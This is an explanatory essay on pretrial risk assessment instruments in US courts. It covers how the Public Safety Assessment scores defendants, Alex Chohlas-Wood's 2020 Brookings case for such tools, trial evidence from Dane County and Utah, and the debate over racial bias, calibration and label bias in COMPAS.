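# Alex Chohlas-Wood on pretrial risk assessment instruments in criminal justice

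## What is a pretrial risk assessment, and what is Chohlas-Wood's position on it?

A pretrial risk assessment estimates how a person accused of a crime will behave if released before trial. Many courts in the United States get this estimate from a risk assessment instrument (RAI), a statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a required court date (failure to appear) or commit a new offence. The term "pretrial misconduct" covers both failing to appear and being accused of a new offence while awaiting trial.

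Alex Chohlas-Wood, a computational social scientist at New York University, gave risk assessment instruments (RAIs) qualified support in a 2020 article for the Brookings Institution, arguing that they can make judges' decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent, provided that courts adopt certain safeguards. *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* covers RAIs in general, including those that inform sentencing. Its first example is a pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is a good place to start because its entire scoring system is public.

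### The decision after an arrest

Ursino, Hamilton and Kigirl, in *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, describe three basic choices for a judge at a defendant's first court appearance: detain the defendant, release them into the community, or release them on payment of bail. They report that US city and county jails held more than 400,000 pretrial detainees, based on 2023 figures.

The mildest order is release on own recognizance, which means release before trial without paying cash bail. A judge may attach conditions to a release, such as monitoring. Cash bail is a sum that the defendant must put up to leave jail, and a defendant who cannot find the money stays there. The harshest order is remand, which is detention without the option of bail. US law leans towards the milder orders. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, cites in *About the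 Public Safety Assessment* the Supreme Court's description of pretrial detention as a "carefully limited exception" to liberty. The initiative also notes in a fact sheet that any conditions must be the least restrictive ones necessary to bring the person back to court and keep them from breaking the law.

Judges often make this decision with little information. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied the PSA in four Utah counties where judges made the first decision without a hearing or any oral statement from the defendant or a lawyer. The judge went online to read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in some cases, the PSA report. Elsewhere, the two sides argue briefly in court. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing where a law intern for the prosecution asked for a $300 cash bond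 and the public defender asked for a signature bond, which requires a promise instead of money up front. The presiding official thought it was a close call, ordered the signature bond and chose to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

Imai and colleagues use "release" to mean a judge's order that no cash bail is required. A defendant with such an order may still stay in jail because of another case, an immigration matter or a psychiatric evaluation.

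### How the PSA turns a record into a recommendation

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created the PSA in 2013. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, the researchers collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could analyse only about half of them, because in the others the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The PSA therefore reflects the behaviour of people whom judges had been willing to release. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have since introduced it statewide, and many cities and counties elsewhere use it.

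Court or pretrial staff first search records to establish nine facts about the defendant: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, failures to appear in the past two years, older failures to appear, and any prior sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not among them. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) bars staff from using juvenile records or anything the defendant says in an interview.

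Software then converts the nine facts into points for each of three outcomes: failure to appear, new criminal arrest and new violent criminal arrest. The weights below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor is not used in that score.

| Factor | Failure to appear | New criminal arrest | New violent criminal arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
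| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more |
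| Failures to appear, past two years | 2 for one; 4 for two or more | 1 for one; 2 for two or more | – |
| Failure to appear, older than two years | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

For failure to appear, the total runs from 0 to 7, and the software converts it to a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. Zero points give a score of 1, one point gives 2, two points give 3, three or four points give 4, five or six points give 5, and seven points give 6.

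In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 30-year-old woman for shoplifting. She has an earlier case still open, which adds 1 point, and one old misdemeanor conviction, which adds another. Eight months ago she missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant, which adds 2. She has no older failures to appear, so her total is 4 points, which gives her a score of 4 out of 6 for failure to appear. Her age doesn't affect that score, but it can affect her score for new criminal arrest. There she has 5 points (3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing) and again scores 4. At 22 she would have 7 points and score 5. The pending charge, which no court has yet upheld, can add more points to the new criminal arrest score than any other single factor.

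Small counting rules can change a score. Suppose the hearing the defendant missed covered two cases. Under the scoring manual, that one absence counts as two failures to appear, so she gets 4 points instead of 2, which raises her total to 6 and her score to 5. If she tells staff she was in hospital that day, the absence still counts, though they can pass her explanation on to the judge.

For the third outcome, the judge sees only whether the defendant has a "violence flag", which appears at four points or more. The shoplifter has two points, so there is no flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) forbids courts to merge the three results into one number or to calculate them by hand, and requires every report to show the defendant's result on each of the nine factors.

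Each jurisdiction turns PSA scores into a recommendation for the judge using its own table, called the decision-making framework. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* uses the newer name "Release Conditions Matrix". The point weights are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework to suit local law, resources and values, so two counties could give our shoplifter identical scores but different recommendations. The framework is thus as much a policy choice as a statistical product, and a national study of the scores alone would not capture its effect on recommendations.

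The judge can ignore the recommendation and release a high scorer or detain a low one, as long as state law allows it. In the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues found that judges were generally harsher than the PSA recommended.

### Arrests, not convictions

Chohlas-Wood's Brookings article mistakenly describes two of the PSA's three scores as the risk that defendants "will be convicted" of a new crime and of a new violent crime. The PSA predicts arrests. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), which predates the article, defined new criminal activity as an arrest for an offence that can carry jail or prison time. The 2020 and 2022 definitions add that an arrest by citation or summons counts, and Imai and colleagues measured the outcome in the same way in 2026. The PSA uses convictions only as inputs from the defendant's past.

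The mistake matters because an arrest is weaker evidence of an offence than a conviction. Prosecutors may drop the case, or a court may acquit. If police arrest members of one group more readily than others for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate that group's offending. Statisticians call this label bias, which occurs when the recorded outcome, such as an arrest, misstates the true one, such as an offence, more for some groups than for others. Chohlas-Wood warned of label bias in the same article, and the correction makes his warning more relevant to the PSA.

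### Chohlas-Wood's work

Chohlas-Wood has worked in both academic research and law enforcement. NYU Steinhardt's *Alex Chohlas-Wood* lists a doctorate in computational social science from Stanford, a former post as director of analytics for the New York City Police Department, and leading roles since 2018 at the Computational Policy Lab, a university group that builds and tests software with public agencies. Chohlas-Wood helped design Patternizr, a tool that helps New York police detectives find crimes that may be related.

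*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a better-known project, software that hides race from prosecutors by removing names, places, physical descriptions and explicit mentions of race from police reports. A prosecutor makes a preliminary decision on the redacted report, then reads the full file and must explain in writing any change to that decision. In the office they studied, the redaction did not substantially alter charging rates, but the researchers had already found little sign of unequal treatment there. California has since made race-blind charging compulsory. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reported that 34 of the state's 58 counties were using the lab's software by July 2025.

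Unlike an RAI, this tool removes information and predicts nothing. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues noted that predictive tools tend to penalize people for what they might do in the future, and that many use group characteristics that raise problems under anti-discrimination law. They argued that their own design avoids many of these difficulties. They do not reject RAIs in this passage, but it shows that they took the legal and moral objections seriously a year after the Brookings article.

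Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, also helps fund Chohlas-Wood's research. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind?* describes the philanthropy's support for a randomized trial of race-blind charging.

### The position in 2020

Chohlas-Wood's case for RAIs starts with the weaknesses of judges working alone. Judges can differ widely in how many defendants they release, statistical models have tended to outperform unaided human decisions, and a simple checklist is easier to inspect than a judge's reasoning. Chohlas-Wood therefore writes that RAIs have the potential to bring "consistency, accuracy, and transparency to judicial decisions". This support is conditional and comes with five recommendations, including leaving the final decision to a human and evaluating each tool in use.

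The Brookings article takes up four criticisms of RAIs:

- lack of individualization, because the score rests on how other people behaved;
- secrecy, where vendors protect their methods as trade secrets;
- possible bias, especially against Black defendants;
- uncertainty about what the tools really change.

Chohlas-Wood approached individualization and secrecy through *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a 2016 case before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had objected to the use of COMPAS, a commercial RAI, at his sentencing, arguing that the sentence reflected the tendencies of a group and not his own case. The court disagreed because the judge had not relied on COMPAS alone. Chohlas-Wood added that a judge's prediction also rests on the past behaviour of similar people. That is a fair answer about prediction, but it leaves out what a judge can learn about one person. The PSA counts a hearing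 missed during a hospital stay like any other missed hearing, while a judge who knows about the hospital stay can discount it. The judge can do so only if someone mentions it, and in the Utah counties the defendant had no chance to do that before the first decision.

The court held that COMPAS's secrecy was acceptable because Loomis could see its inputs and outputs. Chohlas-Wood was less satisfied, pointing out that Loomis could contest the model's use of gender only because he knew about it. The secrecy criticism applies much less to the PSA, since any defence lawyer can repeat the calculation above. The remaining two criticisms depend on evidence from the dispute over racial bias in COMPAS and from a few studies of what happened after courts adopted RAIs.

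Much of the evidence Chohlas-Wood relied on came from close colleagues. Sharad Goel, a co-author of *Blind Justice*, is an author of four of the works in the article's notes. Ravi Shroff is also an author of two of them, including the simulation used as the main example of what a simple RAI could achieve. Shroff now co-directs the research lab that Chohlas-Wood founded at New York University, according to NYU Steinhardt's *Algorithms, Data, and Public Policy Technology Lab*. The argument for accuracy and the defence against the charge of bias therefore rely on one circle of researchers. This is no reason to dismiss the studies, and Chohlas-Wood also cited outside evaluations with less encouraging results.

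The Brookings article is Chohlas-Wood's one solo piece on RAIs. His later research is co-authored and covers the related questions of fairness and court attendance. *Learning to be Fair* (2021), written with Goel and three others, uses the example of a public defender's office deciding which clients should get a free ride to court. The first step resembles an RAI because a statistical model estimates each client's chance of appearing without help, from facts such as age, appearance history and distance to the courthouse. The office then uses the estimate to help allocate rides, whereas a court might have used it to justify detention. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues tested text-message reminders, a cheaper form of help, on 5,709 public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California. They found that the reminders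 cut warrants for missed court dates by about a fifth.

The most recent item is *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), an essay published on 18 November 2026 in Vital City, a New York policy journal. It opens with the city's stalled justice reforms and the burden that reform places on overworked staff. Only this opening is public, and it does not mention RAIs, so it does not show whether Chohlas-Wood's view of them has changed.

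## Do the tools predict better than judges, and do they change what judges do?

Chohlas-Wood's 2020 case for RAIs depends on the assumptions that statistical models predict better than judges and that judges will decide better with a model's help. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate three questions: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and whether judges decide differently when they see its results. These questions are separate because a tool can predict fairly well but no better than a judge, and judges may ignore a tool that predicts better than they do.

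### How well the tools predict

Researchers usually report a tool's predictive power as its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random person who has the predicted outcome than to a random person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In 2021, Desmarais and colleagues reviewed studies of six pretrial RAIs, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the review found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

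Suppose a court releases two defendants, and one later misses a hearing while the other attends them all. A tool with an AUC of 0.64 gives the higher score to the one who misses court in 64 out of 100 such pairs (counting a tie as half), and a tool with an AUC of 0.73 does so in 73. Both are clearly better than a coin toss, but even the better tool gets 27 pairs wrong.

Plain accuracy can be misleading when few defendants commit a new offence. If fewer than 5% do, a tool that rates everyone safe is right more than 95% of the time but gives the judge no useful information. AUC avoids this problem by measuring how well a tool ranks defendants by risk, but it measures only ranking. It does not show whether 10% of defendants with a predicted risk of 10% go on to offend, and few validation studies check this. AUC also cannot determine how much risk justifies bail. Lowering the cut-off means setting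 bail for more people who would have behaved well, while raising it means releasing more who would not, so choosing the cut-off is a policy decision.

### A checklist with two items

Chohlas-Wood relied mainly on a simulation as evidence that a tool can outperform judges. The simulation, from *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020), used 165,000 cases of non-violent offences that a large urban prosecutor's office had charged between 2010 and 2015. Judges had released 69% of these defendants on their own recognizance and set bail for the rest. Individual judges' release rates ranged from half to more than 90% (Chohlas-Wood puts the top of the range at almost 90%).

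The researchers fitted a statistical model to defendants whom judges had released, then rounded its weights to whole numbers. The first version had five factors, including unstable housing, which added points. The researchers warned that this could hurt poorer defendants and, after talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, kept only age and past failures to appear. Defendants aged 18 to 20 get 3 points, those aged 21 to 30 get 2, those aged 31 to 50 get 1, and older defendants get none. One past failure to appear adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The rule is to release anyone with 3 points or fewer. For example, among defendants who have missed court once, a 40-year-old scores 3 and is released, while a 25-year-old scores 4 and faces bail.

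Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 79% of defendants and set bail for about a third fewer people than the judges had (Chohlas-Wood rounds this to 30%). The share who missed court would fall from 13.3% to 13.0%. Complex models using all 64 recorded facts about each case did hardly any better. The judges did worse than the checklist partly because they were inconsistent. They released young defendants with two or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with only one, and a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

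Chohlas-Wood's summary of this result is broader than the study supports. His Brookings article describes 30% fewer detentions without a corresponding rise in "pretrial misconduct", but Jung and colleagues measured only failure to appear, the one risk that judges in that jurisdiction could legally consider. Their simulation therefore doesn't estimate new offences, and it leaves out defendants charged with violence. The study also counts defendants as detained if the judge set bail, although 45% of them eventually got out, so cutting bail orders by a third would not necessarily cut the number of people in jail by a third.

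### The outcomes nobody observes

In any such simulation, when the checklist would release someone the judge kept in jail, nobody can know whether that person would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

One way to estimate what detainees would have done if released is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and record. But the judge may have detained someone for a reason that isn't in the data. If a judge set bail because a defendant seemed likely to leave town, the simulation will underestimate the defendant's risk and make the checklist look better than it is.

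Jung and colleagues used the real outcome where the judge and the checklist agreed, and a model's estimate where they differed. To test how much hidden information could distort the results, they first repeated the calculation for each judge separately. The estimated rate of missed court dates stayed between about 12% and 14%, even for judges who agreed with the checklist in nearly 80% of cases and whose results therefore required few model estimates. They then assumed a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. This typically moved the estimates by half a percentage point. A trait that tripled the odds moved them by about one point.

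These tests support the claim that judges could release many more people without a large rise in missed court dates. They don't show that attendance would improve, because the estimated gain of 0.3 points is smaller than the error that an unmeasured trait with a modest effect could cause.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a different approach by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who studied courts that assigned cases to judges at random. Lenient judges released some people whom stricter judges would have held, so the researchers could see how such people behaved. They had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges held, and they tried several. They estimated that a machine-learning model could cut misconduct, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%.

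### Do models "consistently outperform" judges?

Chohlas-Wood wrote that other studies show statistical models "consistently outperform unaided human decisions". The article cites Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction and a 2006 meta-analysis of the research that followed, both of which compare formulas with professional judgement in general. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed results for judges in particular.

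In laboratory studies, volunteers who read short case descriptions sometimes predict reoffending as well as the algorithm and sometimes do worse. One of their best performances came in an experiment where they learned after each case whether they had been right, which is much faster feedback than any judge gets. Volunteers also work from tidy, relevant facts, whereas judges face police reports, victims' statements and a defendant's demeanour. The studies in which volunteers match the algorithm therefore probably overstate how well judges predict in practice.

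Studies of real judges also disagree. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and put too much weight on the current charge. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes, and found that a model would do better on the decisions where they made them. It was unclear whether replacing every decision with the model's would be an improvement, because that depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

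The least favourable result for the tools comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges made, both for failure to appear and new violent offences. The PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it. The researchers also tried a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge.

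These findings conflict less than they seem to, because in the successful simulations researchers fitted a model to local cases and could try many cut-offs. The PSA uses national weights, and a cautious local decision-making framework will produce many unnecessary bail recommendations even if the scores rank people well. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Chohlas-Wood's. A well-fitted model can outperform judges, but a court cannot assume that the tool it has adopted will do so.

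### After courts adopted the tools

Chohlas-Wood acknowledged that research on the real-world use of RAIs was limited, and the Brookings article cites three studies.

The most favourable study, by Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2016), covers Virginia from 2012 to 2014 and suggests that a court system can reduce pretrial misconduct and incarceration at the same time. It examined Virginia's own tool, not the PSA. Because the tool was studied together with guidance on release and supervision, it is hard to attribute the results to the risk scores alone.

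Redcross and colleagues (2019) studied Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which introduced the PSA in 2014. Release rates rose and the rate of pretrial misconduct did not change. The PSA may have helped, but the county used it as part of wider reforms, and a comparison over time cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the same period.

Stevenson (2018) followed Kentucky from 2009 to 2016 and found limited evidence that RAIs reduced incarceration. It is the longest of the three studies and covers a whole state, so it deserves at least as much weight as the two with more favorable results. But it cannot show what the same judges would have done in those years without the tool.

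A larger body of work has similar weaknesses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis in which Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of risk assessment. With the tools, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. But Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias and called the overall evidence weak.

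### Two randomized trials

A randomized trial removes much of this doubt because the cases that come with a score are chosen at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County trial as the first of its kind in the field. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the trial assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Judges at the first hearing received the PSA for a random selection of cases and decided the others without it. The trial in four Utah counties had a similar design.

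The table uses published counts and percentages. Those for Dane County come from Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used interim data, and those for Utah come from Imai and colleagues. "Release" means release on one's own recognizance.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% |
| Judges ordered release without seeing the PSA | 74.8% | 18.3% |
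| Judges ordered release after seeing the PSA | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed, PSA not seen | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed, PSA seen | 24.5% | 51.7% |

The same PSA recommendation can move a lenient judge towards bail or a strict judge towards release. The PSA recommended release for almost the same share of defendants in Dane County and Utah. Dane County's judges already released three-quarters of defendants, and when they disagreed with the PSA, its recommendation was harsher than their decision in about 70% of cases. Utah's judges released fewer than one in five defendants without the PSA, and their decisions were harsher than its recommendations in about nine out of ten disagreements.

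In Utah, seeing the PSA's recommendation made judges more likely to order release. When the PSA recommended release, judges ordered it in 20% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 28% after seeing it. When the PSA did not recommend release, the rate was about 15% either way. With roughly 5,000 cases in each group, the overall rise of 5.3 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

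Seeing the PSA barely changed the overall release rate in Dane County because it moved judges' decisions in opposite directions. It raised their use of cash bail from 43% to 52% where the PSA recommended cash bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% where the PSA recommended release, so judges were paying some attention to it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that is the rate of agreement among judges who had not seen it. The rate for those who had was 75.5%.) *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that decisions for women were more lenient when judges saw the PSA, while decisions for men changed little.

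Nobody has shown why the two groups of judges differed so much. Procedure may be part of the reason, since Dane County holds a hearing before the first decision and the Utah counties did not. The two places also had different decision-making frameworks and defendants, so their similar recommendation rates don't mean that they applied the same standard.

To test whether the PSA improves decisions rather than just changing them, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Unnecessary bail orders can't be counted directly, because no one observes how those defendants would have behaved without bail, but random assignment still allows a comparison. In a hypothetical example, judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. Without the PSA,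 600 of those 700 behave well, and with it 620 do. Because defendants were randomly assigned, each group contains about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The judges with the PSA therefore imposed bail on about 20 fewer of these people. They also released 20 fewer people who went on to misbehave, so they made about 40 fewer errors in total.

In the real trial, in Dane County, judges' error rate was the same with the PSA as without it. Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) point out in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* that earlier analyses of the trial used only each person's first arrest. A defendant returns for another decision only after a rearrest, which may depend on the judge's first decision. The null result therefore applies to first arrests in one county and provides little evidence about how the PSA works for people who are arrested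 repeatedly.

The published Utah figures imply that police rearrested about 17% of defendants within two years when the judge had seen the PSA, compared with about 16% when the judge had not. This difference could be due to chance, so the trial does not clearly show that the extra releases led to more crime, though it cannot rule out a small increase. Whether the releases were worth that risk depends on how much weight one gives to the harm of cash bail, and Imai and colleagues include such a weight in their proposed triage score.

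The Utah result also qualifies Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review mainly covers work published up to 2025. The share of Utah defendants granted release rose by more than a quarter of its starting level, but it remained below 25%.

### Which judges gain by overriding

Chohlas-Wood accepted that letting judges overrule an RAI may reduce accuracy, but wanted them to keep that power for unusual cases. Any loss of accuracy depends on what judges know beyond the tool's inputs, and on whether they use that knowledge well.

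Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges and found, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. To find out why, the researchers collected further details from the case reports, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these details made a model better at predicting the decisions of the successful judges and worse at predicting those of the unsuccessful ones. This suggests that the successful judges were using the extra information systematically.

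The two groups also reacted to different facts. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances and violent charges against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of pretrial misconduct. The sample is small, but it suggests that overriding the tool helps when a judge knows something relevant that the tool leaves out, and hurts when the judge acts on a detail that seems to indicate risk but predicts it poorly.

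## Are the tools biased against Black defendants?

The public dispute over race and RAIs began with COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case. The news organisation ProPublica investigated its use in Broward County, Florida, where the scores informed bail decisions. Its report, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In the Brookings article, Chohlas-Wood rejected the report's main argument but warned that a tool can still learn bias from the records used to build it.

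### ProPublica's finding

Angwin and colleagues began with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS scored her 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He shoplifted some tools and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary. One pair proves little, because ProPublica estimated that COMPAS ranks about 36 in 100 pairs in the wrong order.

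The main evidence came from more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014, whom the reporters followed for two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk. The percentages below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
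| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |

The fifth row shows the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the tool rated high risk. This rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants, and the gap was the core of ProPublica's case.

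The reporters also made a mistake by dropping people without a new arrest whom they had observed for less than two years, but keeping people with a new arrest no matter how long they had observed them. Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that this raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The rearrest figures in the table are therefore too high, but correcting the error hardly changes the false positive rates.

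ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and the same later conduct. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the comparison left out defendants' answers to a questionnaire, which COMPAS also uses.

### Why a calibrated tool can make unequal errors

Chohlas-Wood replied that an unbiased model can still produce the gap in false positive rates if the groups have different base rates (the share of each group that has the predicted outcome).

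Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. It rates 500 people in Group A as high risk, but 200 in Group B. In both groups, 60% of those rated high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low risk. The tool is therefore calibrated, which means people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
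| Rated high risk and do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Rated low risk and reoffend | 100 | 160 |
| Rated low risk and do not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600, or 33% | 80 of 720, or 11% |

A high rating indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are three times as likely to receive one if they are in Group A. This is because more people in Group A are at high risk, so the tool gives more mistaken high ratings there, and those mistakes are spread over fewer people who would not reoffend.

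A court could bring Group A's rate down to 11% by treating only a third of its high-rated members as high risk. But it would then release 333 people with a 60% chance of reoffending while holding people in Group B with the same chance. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that when base rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can be calibrated and also have equal error rates.

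The example proves that a tool can have unequal false positive rates even if it treats equally risky people the same. Chohlas-Wood called ProPublica's reasoning a "substantial statistical flaw", which is a fair criticism of the inference, though the error rates themselves were sound. Chohlas-Wood also wrote that evidence of discrimination "disappears" when researchers compare people with the same score. In ProPublica's data, Black and white defendants with the same rating were rearrested at only approximately the same rate, but Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often, which counts against the accusation of bias.

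But calibration does not prove that a tool is fair. A tool that gave everyone their group's average risk, 40% in Group A and 28% in Group B, would be perfectly calibrated. It would also ignore everything else about the individual, and a court that detained anyone above 30% would jail all of Group A and none of Group B.

The example also does not settle whether unequal errors are unfair in themselves. Critics can reply that false positives harm people who would not have reoffended, and that such people are wrongly rated high risk three times as often in Group A. But the false positive rate can change even when nobody's treatment does. If police arrested another 1,000 low-risk people from Group A, of whom 800 would not reoffend, the group's rate would fall from 33% to 14%, yet the 200 people wrongly rated high risk would be no better off. The rate is therefore a poor test of the tool, but this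 does not answer the complaint that one group suffers more needless detention. That complaint also depends on whether a 60% risk justifies jail at all.

### When the records are wrong

Both sides of this argument measured reoffending by arrests. In his reply, Chohlas-Wood refers to differences in "underlying offense rates", but ProPublica's data can show only differences in rearrest rates. Some of that difference may come from policing rather than conduct. This is label bias, which Chohlas-Wood treated as one of the most worrying possible sources of discrimination.

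The Brookings article illustrates label bias with marijuana. Black and white Americans have used the drug at roughly equal rates, but courts have convicted Black Americans of possession more often. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups use marijuana, and courts convict 30 in one group and 10 in the other. A model trained on convictions will rate the first group as three times as risky. It will also pass a calibration test, because the test compares its predictions with the same convictions. The calibration test that COMPAS passed therefore cannot detect label bias.

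Adding more data to a model can make the problem worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) consider two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, since offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. But a model that includes the neighbourhood will raise that person's score, because another arrest is more likely. In their simulation, adding the neighbourhood improved predictions of arrest but worsened predictions of behaviour whenever the neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour.

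This supports the PSA's omission of home address. But the omission does not remove the bias already in the record, since the PSA would give these two people the same score even though one had probably offended less.

Chohlas-Wood suggested predicting a better outcome, and proposed convictions for violent crime, which "appear to mirror true underlying rates of victimization". In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested a closely related idea using about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery (36% against 19%) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

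Differences between places explain much of the gap in arrest rates. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's cases with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

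The result supports Chohlas-Wood in one respect, because arrests for violence do not exaggerate Black offending as marijuana convictions do, and if anything understate it. But they are not a reliable measure of offending either. A tool trained on data from both cities would underestimate the risk of violence in Memphis, and Fogliato and colleagues concluded that even arrests for violence are a biased measure. Their data cover only crimes known to the police, and victims report only about two in five violent crimes.

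The study also concerns arrests, whereas Chohlas-Wood wrote about convictions, which depend on prosecutors and courts as well as police. Decisions by prosecutors and courts may add further bias. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) cites research on 48,000 Wisconsin cases in which prosecutors were 25% more likely to drop or reduce the top charge for white defendants than for Black ones.

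Violent crime is only a small part of what pretrial tools predict. Most estimate the chance of any new arrest, including arrests for minor offences, where police have the most discretion. They also predict missed court dates. Courts record these themselves, so policing affects them less, but people may miss a date because they lack transport or childcare, not because they are trying to escape. The Pretrial Justice Institute reports that only 3% of people released on felony charges never appear and are still missing after a year.

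A court trying to follow Chohlas-Wood's advice therefore faces a trade-off. Violent offences may be the fairer outcome to predict, but they are rare, and more than nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for violence before trial. Arrests of any kind are easier to predict because they are more common, but they are more prone to label bias.

### From error rates to consequences

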